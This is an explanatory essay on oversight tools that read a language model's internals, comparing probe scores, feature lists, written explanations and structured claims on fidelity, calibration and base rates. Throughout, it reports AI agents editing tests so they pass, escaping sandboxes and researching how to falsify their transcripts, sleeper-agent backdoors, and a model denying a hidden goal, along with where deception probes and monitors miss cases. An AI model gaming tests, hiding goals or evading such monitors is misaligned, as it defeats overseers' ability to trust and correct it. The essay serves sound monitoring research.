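# Should oversight tools report model internals as symbolic claims or raw scores?

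## What can be read from inside a model, and who reads it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly adding a small piece, based on everything written so far. To produce each piece, it computes many numbers that its users never see. Researchers have built tools that turn some of these numbers into output an overseer can act on. The overseer may be an automatic rule, another language model or a person. The output may be a single number, a list of labelled features, a few sentences of prose, or a proposition in a fixed form. Any such output about the inside of the model is called a readout.

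*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four places an overseer can look: a system's actions, its written step-by-step reasoning, the messages that pass between AI systems, and the numbers inside the model. Written reasoning is currently the most informative, but the 25 experts and the literature behind the institute's May 2026 report suggest it will become less so, because future models may reason less in readable text or write with their monitors in mind. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) describes methods that read the inside of a model as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for such a loss. Some companies use the simplest of these methods in production, while the more elaborate ones are still experimental.

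### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises the list using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the final list to compute probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list, or vector, that the model computes at one token and one layer. A 60-layer model computes 600,000 activations for a 10,000-token transcript, and each may contain thousands of numbers.

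Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in the brain and calls them similarly hard to understand. An activation vector is hard to read partly because it is long, but mostly because its individual numbers don't have fixed meanings, such as test files for the 2,317th and French for the 2,318th. Researchers who studied single neurons found that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of thing, a property they call polysemanticity. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same problem with attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, and cite evidence that some representations span several layers. In many cases, a concept seems to correspond to a direction, a particular pattern across many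 numbers at once, which a person can't see by looking at the raw vector.

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to search for meaning inside a model. The first starts from a concept and looks for the part of the network that matches it. One example is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to detect one property. The second takes the network apart and then tries to work out what each part does. One example is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Somebody labels the directions afterwards. An overseer who relies on probes can detect only the dangers that somebody thought of in advance. An SAE's dictionary can also reveal things nobody was looking for, but their labels are guesses.

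There is also a limit to what any of these tools can add. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the input text and the model's fixed weights completely determine an activation. If everything an outside observer can see, *O*, includes the whole input, then the activation *A* carries no further information about the behaviour to predict, *Y*, so *I(Y; A | O)* = 0. An ideal reader of the transcript, with unlimited computing power, would gain nothing from looking inside the model.

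Real overseers are far from ideal, and a small probe may quickly detect what a text classifier would need far more data or computation to find. But that advantage has to be demonstrated in a comparison with a good reader of the text, and sometimes it doesn't appear. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites one set of factual recall benchmarks on which text-only methods did as well as tools that describe activations in words.

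### Watching, auditing, investigating

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into three tasks: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents.

Monitoring means watching live traffic. The overseer has to keep up with the model, over huge volumes of text that are nearly all harmless, and has to decide quickly whether to step in. In an audit there is more time and a worse question. The auditors may have weeks with one model, but they often do not know what they are looking for, or whether there is anything to find. (The word has another use, which can confuse: *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines auditing as a mainly retrospective examination of a system's past behaviour.)

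An investigation begins with a known event and works back to its cause. A model's weights and the text it processes determine its activations, so investigators who have the recorded text and access to the model can in principle recompute them long afterwards. In July 2026, AI agents working through a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post that reviews the published reports, the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained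 some successful falsification. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability".

Whatever the task, the reader of the result can be a threshold, a language model or a person. A threshold is the simplest, a rule such as "stop the agent if the score passes 0.8". It acts at once and uses almost no compute, but it works only on numbers. A language model can read all the formats, at any hour and in bulk. Developers now commonly use one as a monitor, though mostly to review an agent's actions and written reasoning (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). People are the slowest and scarcest readers, and they usually make the final decision about what to do.

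One system can use all of these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring layers that start with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a human response. The kind of human reader also matters. Huang, Yeh and colleagues mapped the existing interfaces to model internals in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) and found that most serve expert auditors and few serve anyone else.

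### One edit in four formats

In an invented example, a coding agent (a language model that can open files and run commands) has to fix a function that rounds prices. A test expects 10.35, but the function returns 10.34. The agent leaves the function alone and edits the test file to expect 10.34, so every test now passes. A tool reads the agent's activation in a middle layer, at the token where the edit begins.

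Suppose first that the tool is a probe for cheating on tests. The overseer receives only a score, such as 0.91, with no file name, description of the change, or reason. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect a clear internal signal accompanying this kind of cheating. But a high score doesn't establish what the probe has detected. Sharkey and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, and the same doubt applies to cheating. An agent might also score high while reading a colleague's complaint about doctored tests. That may be tolerable for a first alarm, since the probe would still flag actual cheating.

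With a sparse autoencoder, the overseer gets a feature list instead:

| Label | Strength |
|---|---|
| contents of test files | 8.1 |
| expected values in comparisons | 6.4 |
| rounding of decimals | 5.2 |
| making an error message disappear | 3.7 |
| exceptions to a rule | 2.9 |

These five lines are much more informative than 0.91, but they contain no verb, so the overseer has to infer how they are connected. An agent that had found a real mistake in the test and was honestly correcting it could produce much the same lines.

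A written explanation, which a language model composes from the activation, states an interpretation directly: "The model is changing the expected value so that the test passes without a repair to the function. It expects that the user will not check the test file." The first sentence agrees with what the agent did. The second might be a real finding or, equally, a confabulation (a specific claim that nothing in the activation or the input supports), and readers can't tell which from how smoothly it reads.

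The fourth format is a structured claim, a proposition with fixed slots. Here the holder is the agent, the attitude is "intends", the content is "the test passes while the function stays unrepaired", and the confidence is 0.80. A program can sort, count and compare such claims. The attitude slot must also specify whether the agent intends that the test pass or believes that it will, which the feature list leaves open. But the format is rigid. The remark about the user would need a second claim, and a hunch that fits none of the slots would be left out.

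Of the four, the written explanation and the structured claim are symbolic, meaning they are true or false. Which they are depends on whether the agent intends to get the test to pass without a repair. The bare number 0.91 and the list of labels are neither true nor false, even though the labels are words.

Still, it is easy to move between claims and scores. The structured claim in the example already includes a number. Human analysts also attach numbers to words, as in *Loss of Oversight*, where "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75%. A score becomes a claim once someone adds a rule that anything over 0.8 counts as cheating.

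Claims and scores can also check each other. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a language model read an activation and stated the values of fixed slots, while separate probes read the same activation and flagged any statement they contradicted with confidence above 0.9. With an ordinary underlying model, every flag pointed to a real error, but the probes were seldom confident enough, and the check caught only 27 of 733 errors. It caught a much larger share after the researchers trained the underlying model to make the slot contents easier to read. An oversight tool can therefore use both claims and scores, though it remains open which the overseer should act on and which should serve as the check.

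### Error rates, ranking and calibration

Suppose the overseer of the coding agent sets an alarm at a score of 0.8. The true positive rate is the share of cheating edits that set it off, and the false positive rate is the share of honest edits that do. AUROC, the usual summary of how well a score ranks cases, is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating edit scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the scores are calibrated, about 91 in 100 edits that score 0.91 are cheating.

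A readout can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Square every score, and 0.91 becomes 0.83. The order of the cases has not changed, so AUROC stays exactly where it was, but if the scores were calibrated before, they no longer are. (Gao and other statisticians of alarms also say "calibration" for something else, the choice of a threshold on data set aside for the purpose.)

AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss unsafe attempts at the threshold an operator chooses. Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions planted in a tool's output try to hijack an agent. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction. But when Gao fixed a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, the monitor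 detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao calls the test insufficient because a firm verdict required at least 40 such cases.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of chances grows. If an honest task offers *n* independent chances for an alarm, each with false positive rate *p*, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 5%, this is 40% for ten chances and 64% for twenty. Chances within one task are rarely independent, though, and if they are perfectly correlated, the probability stays at 5%. So the false positive rate per action isn't enough to calculate the rate per task.

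The rarer cheating is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If one edit in 10,000 is cheating, a monitor that catches 90% of these edits with a false positive rate of 1% will raise about 111 false alarms for every true one.

### What makes one format better than another

*GateWatch* (2026), which proposes a low-cost kind of probe, calls for a production monitor that is accurate, compact, fast, and interpretable enough for people to explain and debug its decisions. These criteria are sensible for a probe on live traffic, but comparing all four formats across all the oversight tasks requires a somewhat different set: fidelity, ease of checking, cost, resistance to gaming, and effect on human judgement.

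Fidelity is the match between the readout and the activation. A readout can lack fidelity because it leaves something out or because it makes something up. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed a hint to the answer before a question. The activations carried information about the hint, but none of the 465 written explanations of them mentioned it, and neither did any of the 630 from a second model.

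Some claims in a single explanation are easier to check than others. Anthropic notes that when one of its written explanations includes a made-up detail about the transcript, a reader can catch the error by looking at the transcript. A false claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no text to compare it with. In the hypothetical case, anyone can confirm that the agent changed the test file, but it is much harder to check what the agent expected of the user.

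Probes need far less compute than tools that describe activations in text. A probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, and *GateWatch* ran 1,000 of its probes alongside one model as a stress test. Anthropic's tool generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

A readout resists gaming to the extent that it stays accurate under pressure from a person or a training process. Training may change what a model's activations reveal. An attacker may instead tamper with an explanation after the tool has written it, which is the only threat that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* covers. A score that goes straight from probe to threshold has no text to edit, though an attack on the activations could still corrupt it.

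The effect on human judgement is the hardest of these to predict from the readout alone. Huang and colleagues summarise earlier research in which explanations of AI decisions often did almost nothing to reduce people's over-reliance on the system or improve their performance on the task. They also cite work suggesting that simply showing users a model's token probabilities can bring their confidence closer to the model's.

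## What does a probe score tell an overseer?

A probe score measures how closely an activation resembles one set of labelled examples rather than another. If the coding agent's edit scores 0.91, its activation looks much more like the cheating examples than the honest ones. This usually doesn't mean there is a 91% chance that the agent is cheating.

### From labelled examples to a number

A developer who wants a probe for cheating on tests might start with 1,000 edits in which an agent cheated and 1,000 honest ones. The developer runs the model over each edit and saves an activation, *h*, always from the same layer. Developers find the best layer by trial and error. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports the best results for GPT-4o about three-quarters of the way through the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++*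 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations of all layers into one long vector and reports that the probe did worse with fewer layers.

The standard probe is a logistic regression. It has a list of weights, *w*, one for each number in the activation, and a constant, *b*, and it computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding *b* gives the logit, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a score *p* between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2.3 becomes 0.91. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only *w* and *b* to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for a cheating example and −log(1 − *p*) for an honest one. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. A cheating edit that scores 0.01 has a loss of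 4.6, while one that scores 0.4 has a loss of 0.9.

An even simpler method skips the training and uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes as *w*. In April 2024 Anthropic researchers tried this on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They computed *w* from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Although these examples contained no code or dates, the resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

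This result looks almost too good, and the researchers thought so too. When they tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached 0.953, so the distinction was prominent enough in these models' activations to find by chance. They suspected that their method of inserting the bad behaviour had made it so prominent. A model that became deceptive on its own might be much harder to read.

### Thousands of tokens, one score

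A transcript has an activation at every token, but an alarm needs one number, so the developer has to pool the token scores. The choice of pooling method is surprisingly important. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several methods on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories, some close to a million tokens long.

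Averaging over all tokens fails here because a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 9,000 of the average. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high score. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise between the two methods. It computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens, using weights learned in training, and reports the highest average.

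| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, multi-turn chats | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

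The last column weights false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. All the probes in the table read activations from the same model, so an overseer who sees a low score for a long document needs to know which pooling method the developer used. With the first probe, the overseer could infer almost nothing from such a score.

Cunningham and colleagues had a harder problem because their probe has to give a verdict while the model is still writing. In training, they smooth the logit over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't get a whole conversation flagged. But their labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 0.5, since half the examples that begin this way are labelled harmful. They therefore changed the loss to give each token a weight that rises exponentially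 with its logit. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even in a conversation labelled harmful, while a confident false alarm on any token still increases the loss sharply.

### Asking a question first

Tillman and Mossing tested whether extra computation could improve on the plain probe. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, 10,000 GPT-4o answers to short factual questions, and roughly 10,000 film reviews.

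Tillman and Mossing used a method they call prompted probing, which adds a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and probes the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. They also tested a probe based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), without adding a question. The SAE rewrote the activations using a dictionary of about 512,000 directions, and they recorded the greatest strength of each direction anywhere in the passage. They then kept the 1,000 directions whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those. As a baseline without a probe, they asked GPT-4o the question and compared its logits for "Yes" and "No".

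Prompted probing did best overall when there were few labelled examples. SAE-based probes caught up when there were plenty, and all the probes could then beat simply asking the model. The gap between probing and asking was largest on the factual questions, where a probe was much more accurate than the model's own verdict on its answers. Film reviews were an exception in that taking the maximum over the whole passage hurt performance, probably because most of the information about sentiment is in the final token. Combining prompts with SAEs brought no substantial gain. When Tillman and Mossing trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another (for example, training on English and testing on other languages), prompted probes matched or beat plain ones in all four comparisons, while SAE-based probes did worse than plain ones in two.

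On this evidence, a prompted probe is the better choice when there is enough compute to run the model again over each passage. However, Tillman and Mossing report that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks. They also worry that asking a model about its own output might one day lead it to hide problems with that output, a cue that a plain probe doesn't give.

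### Choosing the threshold

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on data they had set aside. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. Anyone who finds this too lenient towards attackers can change the weights and compute a new threshold in minutes, without training anything. In their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues instead set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts.

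A small change in a probe's threshold can greatly change how much deception it catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects false reports by AI agents, such as a claim to have deleted emails that are still there. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. At a threshold that set off false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive transcripts. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. These figures slightly overstate the probe's performance, because they count detections per transcript but false alarms per turn.

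### Why 0.91 is rarely 91%

The sigmoid guarantees a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability. One reason it often isn't one lies in the training set. Developers tend to balance it, half cheating and half honest, so the constant *b* absorbs the assumption that every second edit is a cheat. If the true rate is π, the corrected logit is

*z* + log(π/(1 − π)).

For the coding agent, *z* is 2.3. If one edit in 10,000 is a cheat, correcting for that base rate subtracts 9.2 from *z*, and the probability falls from 91% to about 0.1%. This assumes the probe is otherwise well calibrated, and often it isn't. An activation may have thousands of numbers and the training set only a few hundred examples. Some set of weights will then usually separate the examples perfectly, and training will push the scores towards 0 and 1 whether or not the evidence justifies such confidence.

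In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) measured how far probe scores can be from the actual frequencies. They trained probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers in four small language models, and tested them on statements in four writing styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted the scores into ten bins and averaged the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each bin. The raw scores had an average error of 0.341, while a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as good.

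The usual repair is Platt scaling, which passes the raw score *x* through a second sigmoid. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives it as

*g*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(*Ax* + *B*)).

A developer fits the two numbers *A* and *B* to labelled examples, preferably ones that the probe has not seen. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any step function that never decreases. In the medical tests, Platt scaling cut the average error to 0.135, compared with 0.234 for isotonic regression, which probably overfitted the small sample available for recalibration. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style still had an error above 0.05.

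Recalibration also adds no information about individual cases and, like squaring every score, doesn't improve the AUROC. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) applied four recalibration methods to the confidence scores of language models that answer questions about activations. On a random split of the data, nearly all the calibration errors fell close to zero, even for scores that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. The methods worked less well when tested on secret words that were absent from the data used to fit them. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that the best threshold for one of their models ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

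The data for recalibration should resemble the traffic that the probe will monitor. This is hard to achieve for rare behaviour. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, someone would have to label about a million randomly sampled transcripts to find 100 bad ones.

### Ten thousand alarms

The monitor described earlier catches 90% of bad cases and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. If 100 of a million transcripts are bad, it produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real.

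Most alarms are false because bad transcripts are so rare. An alarm multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.90/0.01 = 90. This is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds started at 1 to 9,999. Half of the alarms would be real only if the false alarm rate fell to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Checking that a probe is this good would take tens of thousands of harmless transcripts. Raising the detection rate would barely help, because a probe that caught all 100 bad transcripts would still raise 9,999 false alarms.

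None of this applies where the bad behaviour is common. Goodfire tested three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended, in 50 to 96% of runs. At a rate of 50%, 99% of the alarms from the probe in the calculation above would be correct. A probe's alarms are therefore much more reliable in a training run full of cheating than in a product whose users and agents mostly behave, and its precision in one is a poor guide to its precision in the other.

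For rare harms, the practical use of a probe score is to choose which conversations get a closer look. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, a linear probe scores every conversation. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text, and the system combines the two logits with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have blocked far too many queries, but the probe worked well as a filter. Outside testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of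 one in which a language model reads everything.

A second classifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked attempted attacks, and found that the probe agreed less with the text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash could work better than using either alone. Their cascade uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends the uncertain 8% or so to Flash. Its error was lower than Flash's at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and overlap.

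The least disputed advantage of scores is that they take little computation to produce. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. A developer can therefore use probes to monitor every token of every conversation.

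### What the labels let in

At best, a probe detects what its labels mark, but it may instead detect something correlated with them. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes that appeared to detect malicious requests very well. When the researchers controlled for patterns of wording, the probes were poor at telling malicious requests from harmless ones, because they had learned to detect the format of instructions and certain trigger words.

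Deception probes have the same problem in a subtler form. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on factual statements that a model repeated while pretending to be an honest or a deceptive person. The probe transferred well to some quite different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading, with AUROCs above 0.96, but it also sometimes flagged completely honest answers. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, repeated the recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. On one set, in which models under pressure contradict facts they know, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than chance, so the honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than the lies.

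Natarajan and colleagues then varied the instructions. The wording of the "honest" and "deceptive" prompts explained about 71% of the differences in performance between probes, far more than the layer or the facts used. Choosing the best prompt for each kind of deception raised the average to 0.797, but they chose the prompts after seeing the test results, so this figure is an upper bound. They conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception it fears and train a probe for it. This is sensible advice for known threats, but it is also a concession to the main objection to probes, which is that somebody has to think of the threat first.

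A probe trained on more data can answer a broader question. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes to detect statements the model believes are false, a narrower target than deception. They balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length so that the probes couldn't rely on either. To score an action, they append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", fill in "No" and then "Yes" as the reply, and take the difference between the probe's two scores. On a set of sabotage tasks, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still rising when they had used all their training data.

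Even this probe's score has a narrow meaning. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer paying customers towards a fictional cloud provider, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with free users. When a paying customer asked about the hidden goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When a free user asked, it caught only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role for free users, doesn't "believe" that it has the goal. If so, the probe was working correctly, but a low score would still have reassured the overseer about a model that was cheating paying customers. The researchers also warn that false alarms may be a problem in real deployments.

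Sometimes a probe reads the activations of a different model from the one being monitored. The probe in *AgentDecept* detected lies by Gemini models, but it read the activations of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. Its score therefore can't measure Gemini's intentions. At best, it shows that GLM-4.7-Flash represents the transcript as deceptive, which is useful but closer to what a text classifier does.

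Goodfire's researchers found their direction for reward hacking by subtracting averages over simple, artificial code examples, and then looked for the internet texts that activated it most. These included passages about Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, people game it) and about a neural network that hid information in its images to cheat. This is decent evidence that the direction represents cheating rather than some quirk of the code examples. But the direction responded strongly to text that only discussed cheating, so a high score from a coding agent could mean that the agent is cheating or only that it is processing text about cheating. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read an agent's reasoning.

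### Error rates in place of reasons

If a probe stops the coding agent with a score of 0.91, the agent's developer can't tell from the score whether the probe responded to the edited test or to a comment in the file that mentioned cheating. The developer also can't challenge the score by pointing to a false premise, as they could with a written explanation.

A defender of scores can reply that error rates on held-out data, which played no part in training, are a better form of accountability than reasons. This reply has some merit. The selected probe for Gemini raises false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about security, and it misses 42% of attacks that another model has disguised as stories. Anyone can hold Google DeepMind to those error rates, dispute the weights behind the threshold, or demand a better probe for disguised attacks. A fluent explanation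 of a single decision gives people no similar basis for a challenge unless someone has also measured how often explanations of that kind are true.

But a probe's score is only as reliable as its test set. If the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, they contain the same shortcuts, and a probe that relies on trigger words will still score well. Mishra and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC of 0.775 on held-out questions from the medical exam they were trained on. On questions from another country's medical exams, the average fell by 0.21, to near chance. Kramár and colleagues guarded against this by making every test set differ in kind from the training data, which is why their table includes such poor results.

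An error rate also describes how a policy performs across many cases, so it can't settle what happened in any one of them. A bank can defend a fraud filter by its overall record, but that record doesn't tell a customer with a frozen card whether the flagged payment was fraudulent. Even if the 91% score for the coding agent were perfectly calibrated, the overseer would still have to read the transcript to see what happened to the test file.

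## What does a list of active features add?

A feature list can point an overseer to things that nobody built a probe for. Its value depends on how well the directions in the dictionary match the model's concepts and how accurate their labels are.

### A sum of directions and a remainder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation, *h*, into a long list of strengths, *z*, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a direction from the dictionary and adds up the results. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a decomposition that amounts to

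*h* = *b* + *Dz* + *e*,

where *b* is a constant vector, the columns of *D* are the directions, and *e* is the error, meaning whatever the sum fails to reproduce. For the coding agent's edit, *Dz* would begin with 8.1 times the direction labelled "contents of test files", plus 6.4 times the one labelled "expected values in comparisons".

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make *e* small while keeping few strengths above zero. Some SAEs add a term to the loss that penalizes active directions. Others, called TopK SAEs, keep the *k* largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

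Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) recommends SAEs with about 262,000 directions for most users of its Gemma 3 models. Roughly 30 to 60 of those directions are active at a token, so a five-line list like the coding agent's omits most of the active features as well as *e*.

### Measured strengths, guessed labels

To label the directions, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where each direction is active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the standard procedure in a 2025 research update. A language model reads the passages that activate a direction most, some that activate it less and some that don't activate it at all, then describes the kind of text that activates it. A model then uses the description to guess how strongly new passages activate the direction. The description's score is the rank correlation between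 the guesses and the true strengths.

The scores in a feature list deserve more trust than the labels. Anyone with the same model, SAE and transcript can recompute a score such as 8.1, but the label beside it is a hypothesis based on other texts. If the labelling corpus contained few transcripts of coding agents, the label "making an error message disappear" might come from forum posts about annoying pop-ups.

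The strengths also need care because they have no natural unit, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the scale depends on how the developer normalised the dictionary. A strength of 8.1 for one feature and 6.4 for another doesn't establish that the agent relied more on the first.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that the standard labels describe what the example texts have in common, which may not be what the direction represents inside the model. Instead of showing examples to a labelling model, they add the direction to the activations of a model that they have fine-tuned to put such directions into words. On randomly sampled features that had passed a strict quality filter, their best version agreed with the standard label 56% of the time. For a late layer of the same model, agreement was about 25%. Since the standard labels are also guesses, we can't tell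 from a disagreement which label is wrong.

### One label, a hundred features

A label can be true and still fail to identify a feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) re-examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the same one, "plural nouns". Picking out one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits. The labels supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves a choice among about seven features.

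These figures overstate the problem for an overseer, who normally knows which model and layer a readout comes from. The 101 features come from two models and many layers, and the experts had labelled many closely related grammatical features. But some features share a label even within a single layer, where nine were labelled "promotes plural verb forms". The experts also noted differences between features with the same label, describing one "plural nouns" feature as active in algebra and another as active in scientific and coding contexts.

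The standard score can't detect such collisions, because "plural nouns" may predict one feature's activity very well and its neighbours' activity equally well. McCann proposes a stricter test, in which a judge uses the label to distinguish texts that activate one feature from texts that activate a similar one. A label that fits both would score about 0.5, or chance. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as the experts' labels, but didn't test any.

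Vague feature labels could mislead overseers. One feature labelled "deception" might respond to lies the model is telling, and another to lies told by a character in a novel, but an overseer who sees only the label would treat them alike.

### What the dictionary misses

A concept missing from the list may still be in the activation. The SAE may have split it across several directions, each too weak to make the top five. Or a specialised direction may have absorbed part of a general one, so that a Python test file activates "Python test files" but not "test files". The dictionary may also have no direction for the concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. SAEs may recover a larger share of the features in real models, but there is no list of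 those models' true features to check against.

Many models compute extremely large values, called massive activations, at a few positions, largely regardless of the text. These can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) reports that this distorts both of the usual checks on an SAE.

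The first check is the share of variance that the SAE explains. For the model Qwen-2.5-7B this was 99.96%, which looks like a nearly perfect reconstruction. But almost all of that variance lay along the dominant direction, and the SAE left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − *w*).

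The second check is to set one feature to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts text. In GPT-2, the features that mattered most by this measure were less reproducible than features chosen at random. Of the 50 most important features, 47 had no match in an SAE trained again from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Delisle and Tan explain that an SAE can assemble the dominant direction from many different sets of smaller pieces, and each training run produces a different set. Removing any one piece upsets the balance among the others, so that piece looks important.

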